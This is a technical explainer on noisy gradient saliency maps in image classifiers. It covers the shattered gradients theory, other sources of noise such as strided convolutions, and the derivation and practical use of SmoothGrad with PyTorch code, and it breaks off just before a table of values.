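# SmoothGrad, shattered gradients and the cost of sampling in saliency maps

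## Why gradient saliency maps of deep networks are noisy

A saliency map scores each part of an input by its influence on a neural network's output. For a photograph, every pixel gets a score, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap. They use these maps to check, for example, whether a tumour detector relies on cell nuclei or on a scanner artefact. The simplest score is the derivative of the output with respect to the pixel, so the simplest saliency map is a gradient, which can be computed with one backward pass through the network.

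In deep networks, the gradient saliency map tends to look like static. Bright pixels are scattered across object and background, and two photographs that look identical can produce rather different maps. The best-known remedy, proposed in *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), is to add random noise to the input many times and average the resulting gradients. The average usually looks cleaner, but computing it accurately takes many samples, and later researchers have looked for ways to use fewer.

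Whether averaging is sensible depends on where the noise comes from. The standard explanation is that the gradients of deep networks "shatter", meaning that gradients at nearby inputs become less correlated as the network gets deeper. A theorem and a clear experiment support this for untrained networks. The evidence is much weaker for trained networks, which are the ones people want to explain.

### Scores, gradients and gates

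An image classifier turns an image $x$ into one number per class, the class score $S_c(x)$, and picks the class with the highest score. To the network an image is a long list of numbers. The classifier VGG-16 takes 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, so its score for "gazelle" is a function of 150,528 variables and has a partial derivative for each of them. Together these derivatives form the vanilla gradient,

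$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Each entry of $M_c$ measures how fast the score would change if the corresponding input value rose by a tiny amount while all the others stayed fixed. Smilkov and colleagues call $M_c$ a sensitivity map.

A network computes its score in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of its partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole network is the product of the Jacobians of its layers. Backpropagation multiplies them starting from the output end and yields all 150,528 derivatives in one pass.

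*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks, sorts layers by whether their Jacobian depends on the input. Dense and convolutional layers multiply their input by fixed weights, so their Jacobian entries are those weights, whatever the input. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small patch, has a Jacobian that depends on which value is largest. The ReLU, the most common non-linearity of the 2010s, outputs $\max(0, a)$ for an input $a$. Its derivative is 1 when $a$ is positive and 0 when $a$ is negative, so it acts as a gate that either passes the gradient through unchanged or blocks it.

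For a plain network of linear layers $W_1, \dots, W_L$, each with ReLUs behind it, and a last weight vector $w$ that produces the score, the gradient is

$$\nabla S_c(x)^\top = w^\top D_L(x)\, W_L \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1,$$

where $D_l(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with the gates of layer $l$ on its diagonal. The input $x$ enters this formula only through the gates. As long as no gate flips, the gradient is constant and the score is a linear function of the image (plus a constant). A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. It cuts the space of images into regions, each with a single gradient, and the gradient jumps at the boundary between two regions.

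The gradient of a ReLU network can jump between nearby inputs, even in a network with one input and two ReLUs. For example, $f(x) = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 1)$ has slope 1 between 0 and 1, and slope −1 above 1. The output is 0.999 at both $x = 0.999$ and $x = 1.001$, but the gradients there have opposite signs. A gradient saliency map would therefore mark the input as raising the score at the first point and lowering it at the second.

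Jumps alone need not produce noise, though. If a network has very many gates and each contributes little, the gradient could change gradually from one image to the next, in tiny steps. So we need to know how the jumps add up as the network gets deeper.

### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this in a network with one input and one output, so its derivative is easy to plot. The network has 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random weights, as at the start of training. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart. If all the units were linear, the plot of derivative against input would be a horizontal line.

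With a single hidden layer, the derivative at $x$ is the sum of the output weights of all units whose gates are open at $x$. As $x$ moves to the right, gates open one after another and each adds a random number to the sum. The sum therefore follows a random walk, which becomes Brownian motion in the limit of infinitely many units. A plot of the derivative looks like brown noise. It is ragged in detail, but neighbouring values are close because they share nearly all their terms.

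With 24 hidden layers the plot looks like white noise, and the derivative at one grid point doesn't help predict the derivative at the next. Balduzzi and colleagues also computed the autocorrelation function, which gives the correlation between derivatives as a function of their distance on the grid. Averaged over 20 random networks, this function quickly approaches that of white noise as depth grows. In *Differential Functionalism*, a paper about the structure of conscious experience, Balduzzi (2026) repeated the experiment as a model of a mind that cannot yet parse its surroundings, and found that gradients at neighbouring grid points were almost perfectly correlated at depth 2 and uncorrelated at depth 24.

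A counting argument explains this. Multiplying out the product of matrices above gives the gradient as a sum over paths from input to output, each passing through one unit in every layer. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its gates are open, and nothing otherwise. At initialization the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, so the contributions of two different paths are uncorrelated. The covariance between the gradients at two inputs therefore comes only from paths that are open for both.

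Now count, for $L$ layers of $N$ units:

- There are $N^L$ paths. If half the gates in each layer are open for a given input, $(N/2)^L$ paths are open.
- The usual initialization for ReLU networks gives each weight a variance of $2/N$, so the contribution of a path has variance $(2/N)^L$. The variance of the gradient is $(N/2)^L (2/N)^L = 1$ at any depth. The gradient neither vanishes nor explodes.
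- If a quarter of the units in each layer are open for both inputs, there are $(N/4)^L$ co-active paths, and the covariance is $(N/4)^L (2/N)^L = 1/2^L$.

Since the variance is 1, the correlation is also $1/2^L$, which is about 0.001 at 10 layers and 0.00000006 at 24. Gradients become less correlated with depth but stay the same size, so shattering is separate from the older problem of vanishing and exploding gradients.

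The figure of one quarter in this argument is an assumption, and it is the most important one to check for saliency maps. A quarter of the gates would be open for both inputs in a pair if each gate were equally likely to be open or closed, independently for each input. Balduzzi and colleagues call such pairs "typical datapoints" and assume that all pairs are typical. In their simulations, the assumption holds on average with batch normalization, which shifts and rescales the input of each unit to mean zero and variance one over a batch of data. Without batch normalization, the share of co-active gates rises with depth, and by layer 50 each unit is either open for every input or closed for every input. A unit that is always open is effectively linear, so the gradients of a network of such units shatter little.

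An image and a barely perturbed copy of it are also far from typical, because they agree on most gates. The same count applies to them if we suppose that, in every layer, a fraction $q$ of the gates open for one image are also open for the other. The correlation between the gradients is then $q^L$, and setting $q = 0.5$ recovers the theorem. At 24 layers, the correlation is still 0.79 with $q = 0.99$, but only 0.08 with $q = 0.9$. (A constant $q$ is a simplification, since the difference between two inputs can grow or shrink as it passes through the layers.) In a deep network, a modest disagreement among gates can therefore leave the gradients almost uncorrelated, but the theorem doesn't determine how many gates a small perturbation flips, which has to be measured. In the one-input network at 24 layers, a step of 0.016 flipped enough gates to have this effect.

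### Skip connections slow the decay

Most image classifiers since about 2016 have skip connections. In a residual network, or resnet, each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so a path can bypass a layer and its gates. Paths that bypass many layers are more likely to be open for both inputs.

Balduzzi and colleagues calculated that each layer of a resnet without batch normalization multiplies the variance of the gradient by $1 + 1$ and the covariance by $1 + \tfrac12$. After $L$ layers the correlation is $(3/4)^L$, so it still decays exponentially, while the variance explodes. Rescaling the layers keeps the variance from exploding but doesn't change the correlation.

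Batch normalization changes the picture. The variance of the running sum grows with each layer, and normalization divides by it, so the layer at depth $l$ adds only about $1/l$ of what is already there. Later layers have less and less power to disturb the gradient. The correlation now falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ is a constant by which the network multiplies each layer's contribution before adding it. Some designers set $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.3 to keep training stable; the original resnet has no such factor, which amounts to $\beta = 1$. For 100 layers the predicted correlation is 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta = 1$. (The 0.7 comes from the exact product in the proof, about 1.41 divided by 1.99. The short formula, which holds for large $L$, would give 1.)

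| Network at initialization | Correlation between gradients | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward | $1/2^L$ | 0.001 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Resnet, no batch normalization | $(3/4)^L$ | 0.06 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Resnet, batch normalization, $\beta = 1$ | about $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Resnet, batch normalization, $\beta = 0.1$ | about $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ for large $L$ | 0.96 | 0.71 |

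The last two rows use the exact products. All four rows are for typical pairs of inputs, so an image and its near-copy should do better in every row than the table shows.

The proofs cover only fully connected layers. For convolutional networks, Balduzzi and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They built plain networks and resnets of 2 to 50 layers and computed each network's gradients for 256 random photographs. They then compared the gradients with a matrix of Gaussian noise using effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the gradients span. As depth increased, the plain networks' gradients approached noise much faster than the resnets' did. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment used different photographs, so it doesn't directly test how gradients vary between near-copies of one photograph.

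### From training to explanation

Balduzzi and colleagues studied shattered gradients to explain why resnets train so much better than plain networks of the same depth. They argued that gradient descent makes no progress when it averages gradients that behave like white noise. To test this, they devised an initialization that makes a ReLU network exactly linear at the start of training, so its gradients are not shattered at that point. With it, they trained plain networks of nearly 200 layers to an accuracy comparable to that of resnets, while an ordinary ReLU network of that depth did worse than a linear classifier.

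The theory in "The Shattered Gradients Problem" applies to networks at initialization. The paper says shattering is expected to decrease during training, but it reports no measurement of shattering in a trained network. It calls the effect of shattering on training an open problem.

Research on explanations took up the idea gradually. In the same year, Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the derivative of the class score "may fluctuate sharply at small scales", so that the visible noise comes from "essentially meaningless local variations". They called this a conjecture and asked for evidence for or against it. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) still lists discontinuous gradients as one of several hypotheses. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) then links the two lines of work, saying that the scattered pixels may be related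 to shattering. Later that year, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) states without qualification that the white-noise look of several kinds of map is "caused by shattered gradients". In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (2025), Hill, McKee and colleagues call shattering a "well-known" problem that SmoothGrad was designed to relieve, and attribute it to the network's non-linearities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes shattering in a catalogue of the ways attribution fails.

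Evidence from trained networks grew much less than confidence in the explanation did. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, fed VGG-16 consecutive frames of a video of an athlete lifting a barbell, and plotted the score for "barbell" along with its gradient. The gradient changes much more quickly than the score. Smilkov and colleagues plotted the derivatives for a single pixel of one image along a short line, and these also swing widely. Both plots support the most important claim for saliency maps, that a trained network's gradient can change a lot while its prediction hardly changes. Neither plot comes with a correlation value, and neither shows that the fluctuations are white noise, that they grow with depth, or that they are typical of images in general.

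It isn't obvious whether training should increase or reduce shattering. The theorem needs independent weights, because only then do different paths cancel in the covariance. Training makes weights depend on one another, so two gradients can be correlated even if they share few open paths, which is a reason to expect less shattering. But training rewards correct outputs regardless of how smoothly the derivatives vary, as Smilkov and colleagues point out. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, go further, describing the irregularity as "baked in by training" and citing the shattering result among their reasons. That result doesn't support their claim, since Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to have the opposite effect. It is safest to measure the gradients of the network being studied.

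### Following the gradient along a short line

Smilkov and colleagues chose an image $x$, drew one sample of random noise $\epsilon$ with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value, and moved in a straight line from $x$ to $x + \epsilon$. The two ends look the same to a person, and the model classified every image on the way correctly. At each step they recorded the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel. They divided these by the largest entry of the whole gradient at that step, because sharp fluctuations would not matter in a pixel that never contributes visibly to the map.

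Shattering is easy to see when the inputs lie along a line, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out for their own grid, but hard to see when they are random images scattered through a high-dimensional space. Anyone with access to the gradients can test for shattering by combining Smilkov's plot with Balduzzi's correlations.

1. Pick an image and the class to explain. Draw $\epsilon$ with standard deviation 0.01, in the units in which the network receives its input. If values run from 0 to 1, this is about two and a half grey levels of an ordinary 8-bit image. Look at both ends to confirm that they match.
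2. Put the network in evaluation mode, so that dropout and batch statistics add no randomness of their own. Compute the vanilla gradient $g_k$ at $x + \tfrac{k}{K}\epsilon$ for $k = 0, \dots, K$, with $K$ around 100. Record the class score at each point as well.
3. Plot the derivatives of a few pixels that are bright in the map of $x$, as fractions of the largest entry.
4. Compute the correlation between $g_k$ and $g_{k+1}$ over all their entries and average it over $k$. Do the same for points 2, 5, 10 and 50 steps apart, and for the two ends of the line.
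5. Repeat for several draws of $\epsilon$ and several images.

The correlation in the theorem is an average over random weights. A trained network has only one set of weights, so the average over pixels, lines and images has to replace the average over weights.

The correlation between gradients at neighbouring points is hard to interpret without the length of the step between them. In a ReLU network it always approaches 1 as the step shrinks, because two points in the same linear region have the same gradient. The distance at which the correlation drops to, say, one half is more useful. A step that changes each pixel only slightly can also be long in the space of images. Noise of 0.01 on each of 150,528 values adds up to a distance of about 3.9, so the step can easily cross boundaries between linear regions.

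If the correlation stays near 1 from one end to the other but the map looks like static, the static is not due to local fluctuation at this scale, and averaging over noise of this size would return nearly the same map. If the correlation collapses while the class score stays flat, the network behaves as the shattering account predicts, and the vanilla gradient at $x$ describes little beyond $x$ itself. The rate of the collapse is also relevant to how many samples an average needs. If the correlation collapses and the score changes greatly, the network distinguishes between the images, and the test should start over with less noise.

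A low correlation may also mean that the saliency map has shifted. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* starts from the same sum over paths and argues that, in convolutional networks, noise on the input moves the map's pattern sideways. A pattern of fine lines shifted by two pixels has almost no pixel-by-pixel correlation with the original, though the two maps look alike to a viewer. A shifted map can be distinguished from a scrambled one by sliding one of the maps a few pixels in each direction, recomputing the correlation each time, and keeping the highest value. Shifts also matter when treating the noise, because averaging shifted patterns blurs them.

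### Noise with other causes

The line test is useful because a saliency map can look noisy even when the gradient doesn't vary between inputs. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its gradient is the same list of weights for every image. If those weights vary erratically from pixel to pixel, the map looks like static, yet the correlation along any line is exactly 1 and averaging doesn't change the map. Shattering concerns only how the map varies across inputs, but deep networks also have sources of roughness across the pixels of a single map.

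The best-understood cause of this noise is downsampling. Convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it, often with a convolution of stride 2, which moves its window two pixels at a time. Which kernel weights a pixel is multiplied by then depends on its position. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give a minimal example with a 16 × 16 image and a 2 × 2 kernel whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. With stride 2, each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 everywhere else. The function is linear, so this grid is the same for every image, and adding noise to the input can't remove it.

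*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points to an extreme case, the 1 × 1 convolutions with stride 2 in ResNet34 and ResNet50. These use one position in four, always on the same grid, and pass no gradient to the other three. Skip connections protect these networks against shattered gradients, but the strided convolutions add a different source of noise.

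Herdt and colleagues measured how much of the noise in real maps comes from this source. They replaced every strided convolution except the first with a small substitute, bilinear downsampling between two ordinary convolutions, and trained the substitutes to reproduce the outputs of the originals. ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.15% to 76.05% for ResNet50 and from 73.29% to 73.12% for ResNet34. The total variation of the gradient maps, which is the summed difference between neighbouring pixels after rescaling, fell by 31.5% on average, with a range from 18.2% to 58.0% across models and layers. They had applied SmoothGrad with 20 noisy copies to every map, from both the original and the modified networks. So a good part of the roughness that remains after averaging 20 samples can be removed by changing the architecture.

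The result covers only gradients with respect to hidden layers, where Herdt and colleagues find the checkerboard dominant. The checkerboard's share at the input may be different. The cleaner maps also come from the substitute network, which agrees closely with the original but is not identical to it. Herdt and colleagues also tried keeping the original weights and averaging each strided convolution over four one-pixel shifts. Averaging in the forward pass cut the accuracy of ResNet34 to 53.25%. The predictions don't change if the averaging is done only in the backward pass, but they concede that nobody knows whether the map still explains the model in that case.

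Max pooling has a similar effect. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces the gradient of a ResNet50 backwards from the prediction and measures its spatial frequencies at each layer. The gradient shows no strong high-frequency artefact in the block nearest the prediction, but its high-frequency content grows towards the input. Max pooling leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, while average pooling reduces the power at those frequencies.

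Periodic noise of this kind is easy to recognize by splitting the map into four sets of pixels, according to whether the row and column are odd or even, and comparing their average absolute gradients. In a map without a grid, the four averages are about equal. If a difference persists along the whole line from $x$ to $x + \epsilon$, the architecture is probably the cause.

Saturation, sometimes mentioned as a further cause of noise, explains why important features are missing from a map but not why features appear scattered. When a feature matters so much that the score has levelled off with respect to it, its derivative is close to zero, and the map is dark where it should be bright. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* rightly treats saturation separately from shattering.

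A saliency map may look noisy because the network really does base its decision on pixels scattered across the image. Smilkov and colleagues raise this hypothesis first and grant that it cannot be ruled out in advance, and *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* lists it under the name of truthful saliency maps. In a strict sense the map is always correct, since backpropagation computes the derivative exactly (up to rounding). But the derivative describes infinitesimal changes to one image, whereas a person who looks at a saliency map wants to know what the network responds to in images like this one. If a scattered pattern persists as the image changes slightly, it holds for a whole neighbourhood of images, and there is a fair case for taking it at face value. A pattern that keeps changing over such small steps is still true of each image, but it tells the viewer little about the neighbourhood.

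*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) observes that SmoothGrad and many related methods explicitly or implicitly replace the model with a smoother surrogate to improve visual quality. A cleaner map may therefore be clean because of the surrogate, so it doesn't settle why the original map was noisy.

### Networks with smooth activations

The discussion of flipping gates so far assumed ReLUs, but many current networks, vision transformers in particular, use smooth activations. The two common ones are GELU, $a\,\Phi(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and SiLU, $a/(1 + e^{-a})$. Both look like a ReLU with a rounded corner. Their derivative rises from about 0 to about 1 over a few units of $a$, so the gate changes gradually instead of flipping. The gradient of such a network has no jumps, so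 the explanation based on regions and discontinuities does not literally apply.

The gradient can still change rapidly without jumping. The path argument also holds when each gate varies smoothly instead of switching between 0 and 1. For two unrelated inputs, each layer then multiplies the correlation between their gradients by the square of the average gate value divided by the average squared gate value. This ratio is 0.5 for ReLU and 0.55 for GELU, if the inputs to the GELU units are standard normal. After 10 layers, the correlation is 0.001 with ReLU and 0.002 with GELU, so smoothing the activation function makes almost no difference for unrelated images.

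The choice of activation matters more when the two inputs are nearly identical. With ReLUs, the share of gates that disagree grows in proportion to the distance between the inputs, which is also why the shallow network's derivative looks like a random walk. With smooth gates, the loss of correlation grows with the square of the distance, which is far less at very small distances. A GELU network should therefore pass the line test at some small enough scale. That scale may be larger or smaller than the noise a person fails to notice, depending on how strongly the layers amplify small differences, and the choice of activation does not determine that. Myana and colleagues assume in their analysis that the gradient changes by at most a constant times the distance between inputs. Smooth activations can satisfy this assumption, while ReLUs violate it wherever the gradient jumps. Similarly, though,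 they note that the constant is generally intractable to compute for deep networks.

Their experiments give a rough comparison across architectures. They estimated the noise variance in saliency maps of ImageNet classifiers and reported its negative base-10 logarithm, so higher numbers mean cleaner maps. One column is for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a black image to the input, and another is for SmoothGrad. None of the maps are vanilla gradients.

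| Network | Activation | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 6.59 | 10.14 |
| EfficientNet | SiLU | 6.88 | 8.73 |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 7.22 | 9.26 |
| DeiT3 | GELU | 7.16 | 9.59 |

Under Integrated Gradients, maps from the three networks with smooth activations have about two to four times less noise variance than the ReLU network's map. Under SmoothGrad, the ReLU network has the cleanest map of the four. The table can't isolate the effect of smoothness, because the networks differ in much more than their activations and both methods average gradients, which hides some of the noise in the raw gradients. It does show that maps from smooth networks are not reliably cleaner.

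The theorems don't cover transformers. Attention is a different kind of non-linearity, and counting open gates doesn't capture how its Jacobian depends on the input. Transformers combine skip connections with normalization, so the closest case that Balduzzi and colleagues analysed is the resnet with batch normalization, where correlations decay slowly. That is a reason to expect milder shattering than in VGG-16, but a weak one until somebody publishes the correlations for transformers. The line test needs only gradients, so it works on a transformer as it does on a ReLU network.

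## What SmoothGrad computes and how to run it

To state SmoothGrad's average exactly, write $f$ for the score of the class being explained. For an image $x$ and $n$ independent draws of noise, Smilkov and colleagues compute

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Every input value gets its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. The network itself stays as it is. As the sample count $n$ grows, the average settles on the expected gradient,

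$$G_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x + \epsilon)\big].$$

The attribution method Expected Gradients averages over baseline images instead and is unrelated to this quantity. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, keep the two formulas strictly separate. The noise level determines which quantity SmoothGrad estimates, while the accuracy of the estimate depends on the sample count. The difference between $\hat M$ and $G_\sigma$ is the sampling error.

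Smilkov and colleagues wanted to smooth the gradient with a Gaussian kernel. They judged the exact average, $G_\sigma$, intractable in a space with so many dimensions, so they estimated it by sampling. To understand what we can learn about a network from a SmoothGrad map, we therefore have to look at $G_\sigma$ first.

### The gradient of a smoothed model

The smoothed model $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E[f(x+\epsilon)]$ is the average class score over all noisy copies of $x$. Its gradient equals the expected gradient of $f$ over the same noise.

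1. Write the average as an integral over the Gaussian density $p_\sigma$, which is proportional to $e^{-\|u\|^2/2\sigma^2}$:
$$f_\sigma(x) = \int f(x+u)\,p_\sigma(u)\,du.$$
2. Substitute $z = x + u$. The result is the convolution of $f$ with a Gaussian, and $x$ now appears only in the density:
$$f_\sigma(x) = \int f(z)\,p_\sigma(z-x)\,dz.$$
3. Differentiate with respect to $x$. The gradient of $p_\sigma(z-x)$ is $\frac{z-x}{\sigma^2}\,p_\sigma(z-x)$, and $z - x$ is just the noise, so
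$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\epsilon\, f(x+\epsilon)\big].$$
4. Integrate by parts, one input value at a time. This moves the derivative from the density back to $f$. The boundary terms vanish because the tails of a Gaussian shrink faster than $f$ grows.

Together the steps give

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\epsilon\, f(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

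The second equality is Stein's identity, also called Stein's lemma. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) uses it to prove the first equality for SmoothGrad, assuming that $f$ is locally Lipschitz (near any point, its output changes by at most a constant times the change in input). *GLIME* (2023) also gives the second equality for SmoothGrad.

Step 4 needs $f$ to have no jumps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* assumes only that $f$ is locally integrable and that its gradient doesn't grow too fast, which is slightly too weak because it allows jumps. For example, a function that is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones has a gradient of 0 everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns 0 for any number of samples, even though the smoothed function rises. Step 4 works for ReLU networks because their score is continuous and grows at most linearly. Their gradient is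 undefined at kinks, but the kinks have zero volume, so a noisy copy of the input lands on one with probability zero.

Step 3 holds even where $f$ jumps. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) therefore recommends the form with $\epsilon f(x+\epsilon)$ for functions that are not absolutely continuous, such as a network with hard thresholds. It also recommends this form when the gradient is unavailable, as with a model behind a web interface that returns only scores. The textbook also notes that the estimator is unbiased for the gradient of $f_\sigma$ but biased for the gradient of $f$. The same is true of SmoothGrad, so more samples don't bring the map closer to the vanilla gradient.

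The form without gradients needs far more samples. If $f$ is linear with weights $w$, every gradient sample equals $w$ exactly, so SmoothGrad needs only one. A single sample of $\epsilon_i\,(f(x+\epsilon) - f(x))/\sigma^2$ has the right mean, $w_i$, but its variance is $\|w\|^2 + w_i^2$. (Subtracting $f(x)$ doesn't change the mean, since the noise averages to zero.) With 150,528 inputs and weights of equal size, the standard deviation of one sample is about 388 times the weight it estimates, and reducing the error to the size of the weight takes about 150,000 forward passes.

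Agarwal and colleagues found a third interpretation of the same quantity. LIME explains a model's output by perturbing the input, recording the resulting outputs and fitting a simple model to them. They prove that when LIME uses Gaussian perturbations and a plain least-squares fit, the fitted slopes converge to the expected gradient. In both methods, the score for input value $i$ is the covariance between that value and the output across noisy copies, divided by $\sigma^2$. With enough samples, a SmoothGrad map is therefore the best linear description of how the class score varies in a neighbourhood whose size is set by $\sigma$.

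### A single ReLU by hand

Let $f(x) = \max(0, x)$ for a scalar $x$, and let $\sigma = 0.2$. The vanilla gradient is 1 at $x = 0.1$ and 0 at $x = -0.1$.

Each noisy copy has gradient 1 if $x + \epsilon$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the expected gradient is the probability that the gate is open, $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, with the same $\Phi$ as in the GELU. This is $\Phi(0.5) = 0.69$ at $x = 0.1$ and $\Phi(-0.5) = 0.31$ at $x = -0.1$. With ten noisy copies at $x = 0.1$, about seven would have an open gate.

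The smoothed model gives the same answer. Averaging $\max(0, x+\epsilon)$ over the noise yields

$$f_\sigma(x) = x\,\Phi(x/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(x/\sigma),$$

with $\varphi$ the standard normal density. This is a ReLU with a rounded corner. When we differentiate it, the two terms that contain $\varphi$ cancel and $\Phi(x/\sigma)$ remains. The output has changed too: at $x = -0.1$ the ReLU returns 0, while the smoothed model returns 0.04.

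The two-ReLU function from the previous section, $\max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-1)$, switches its gradient from 1 to −1 at $x = 1$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, its expected gradients at 0.999 and 1.001 are 0.004 and −0.004. Smoothing removes the sudden reversal and gives values near zero around the function's peak, where the score on balance neither rises nor falls.

In a deep network, each noisy copy opens and closes many gates at once, and a gate in layer 5 depends on those in layers 1 to 4. The average gradient then has no formula as simple as $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, so people estimate it by sampling.

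### Running SmoothGrad

1. **Choose the output score.** Smilkov and colleagues differentiate the class score, before any conversion to probabilities. InterpretDL, an open-source interpretation library, takes the gradient of the probability unless the user asks for something else. The choice affects the average. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ equals the gradient of the difference between the two scores times $p(1-p)$. A noisy copy with $p = 0.5$ therefore counts about 25 times as much as one with $p = 0.99$, and a few copies on which the network is unsure can dominate the map. Fix the class once, on the clean image. If the code picks the top class anew for every copy, the average mixes explanations of different classes.

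2. **Put the noise on the right scale.** People usually quote the noise level as a fraction of the range of input values, and Smilkov and colleagues liked the maps they got with 10% to 20%. The fraction has to be converted into the units in which the noise is added. Many ImageNet classifiers expect inputs from which a mean has been subtracted and which have been divided by a standard deviation of about 0.225. On the original scale from 0 to 1, 15% noise means $\sigma = 0.15$, which becomes about 0.67 after that step. Someone who adds noise of 0.15 to the normalized image is really using about 3%. Clipping noisy values back into the permitted range changes the distribution of the noise, and the identities above then hold only approximately.

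3. **Run the network forward and backward on each copy.** Keep it in evaluation mode, as for the line test. The copies can go through in batches, since in that mode they don't affect one another. The cost is $n$ forward and $n$ backward passes, where Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50.

4. **Average the gradients with their signs.** It costs almost nothing to sum the squares as well, and the variants described below can then be read off the same run.

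In PyTorch, for a batch that contains one image, the last two steps look like this:

```python
def smoothgrad(model, x, c, sigma, n):
    total = torch.zeros_like(x)
    total_sq = torch.zeros_like(x)
    for _ in range(n):
        z = (x + sigma * torch.randn_like(x)).requires_grad_(True)
        g, = torch.autograd.grad(model(z)[0, c], z)
        total += g
        total_sq += g ** 2
    mean, mean_sq = total / n, total_sq / n
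    return mean, mean_sq, mean_sq - mean ** 2
```

5. **Decide what to do with signs.** The result has positive and negative entries, and a heatmap needs a rule for them. Smilkov and colleagues found that the rule should depend on the data. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the digit is always white on black, so a positive gradient means evidence for the class. In ImageNet they got clearer pictures from absolute values. Their explanation is that a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients and a bright ball on a dark background gives positive ones, though the ball matters equally in both.

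6. **Merge the colour channels.** A pixel has three scores, one per colour, and the map shows one. Adding the absolute values and taking the largest are both defensible. Adding the signed values is risky, because a pixel with 0.3 for red and −0.3 for blue would come out as 0.

7. **Cap the outliers.** A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If the largest one sets the colour scale, the map can come out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, which in a 224 × 224 map affects about 500 pixels, and *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* follows them. The capped map is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, after which the brightness of two maps can no longer be compared.

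Some people then multiply the map by the image. This makes sense for a linear model, where each pixel contributes its weight times its value to the score. But multiplying also copies edges from the image into the map, and if black has the value 0, the map is zero at every black pixel. Smilkov and colleagues point out that such a map could never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network had recognized the ball.

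### Absolute values, squares and variances

Any rule for handling signs, such as taking absolute values, should come after averaging the gradients. At the peak of the two-ReLU function, the slope is +1 at half the noisy copies of the input and −1 at the other half, so the slopes average to 0 but their absolute values average to 1. Taking absolute values first therefore estimates a different quantity from the expected gradient, and more samples will not remove the difference.

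Papers differ on whether to take absolute values before or after averaging. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines SmoothGrad with the absolute value inside the average, then notes that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model. The formula of Smilkov and colleagues averages signed gradients. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) also shows absolute values for colour images, but takes them after averaging, so the average itself is still the gradient of a smoothed model.

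Averaging is meant to cancel noise, and taking absolute values first prevents this. Suppose a background pixel's gradient across noisy copies follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 25 copies, the absolute value of the average is typically about 0.16, and it goes to 0 as copies are added. The average of the absolute values stays near 0.80 however many copies are used.

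Two further variants have names. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each gradient before averaging. VarGrad, which appears in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), takes the variance of the gradients across noisy copies. Writing $g_i$ for the derivative with respect to input value $i$ at a noisy copy, we have

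$$\underbrace{\mathbb E[g_i^2]}_{\text{SmoothGrad-Squared}} = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb E[g_i]\big)^2}_{\text{expected gradient, squared}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[g_i]}_{\text{VarGrad}}.$$

Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two variants produce similar maps, and that for many images the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient. By the equation, this is exactly when the variants should agree. Both then mostly measure how much the gradient fluctuates, which SmoothGrad tries to remove.

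The following values are for one input, $\sigma = 0.2$ and unlimited samples.

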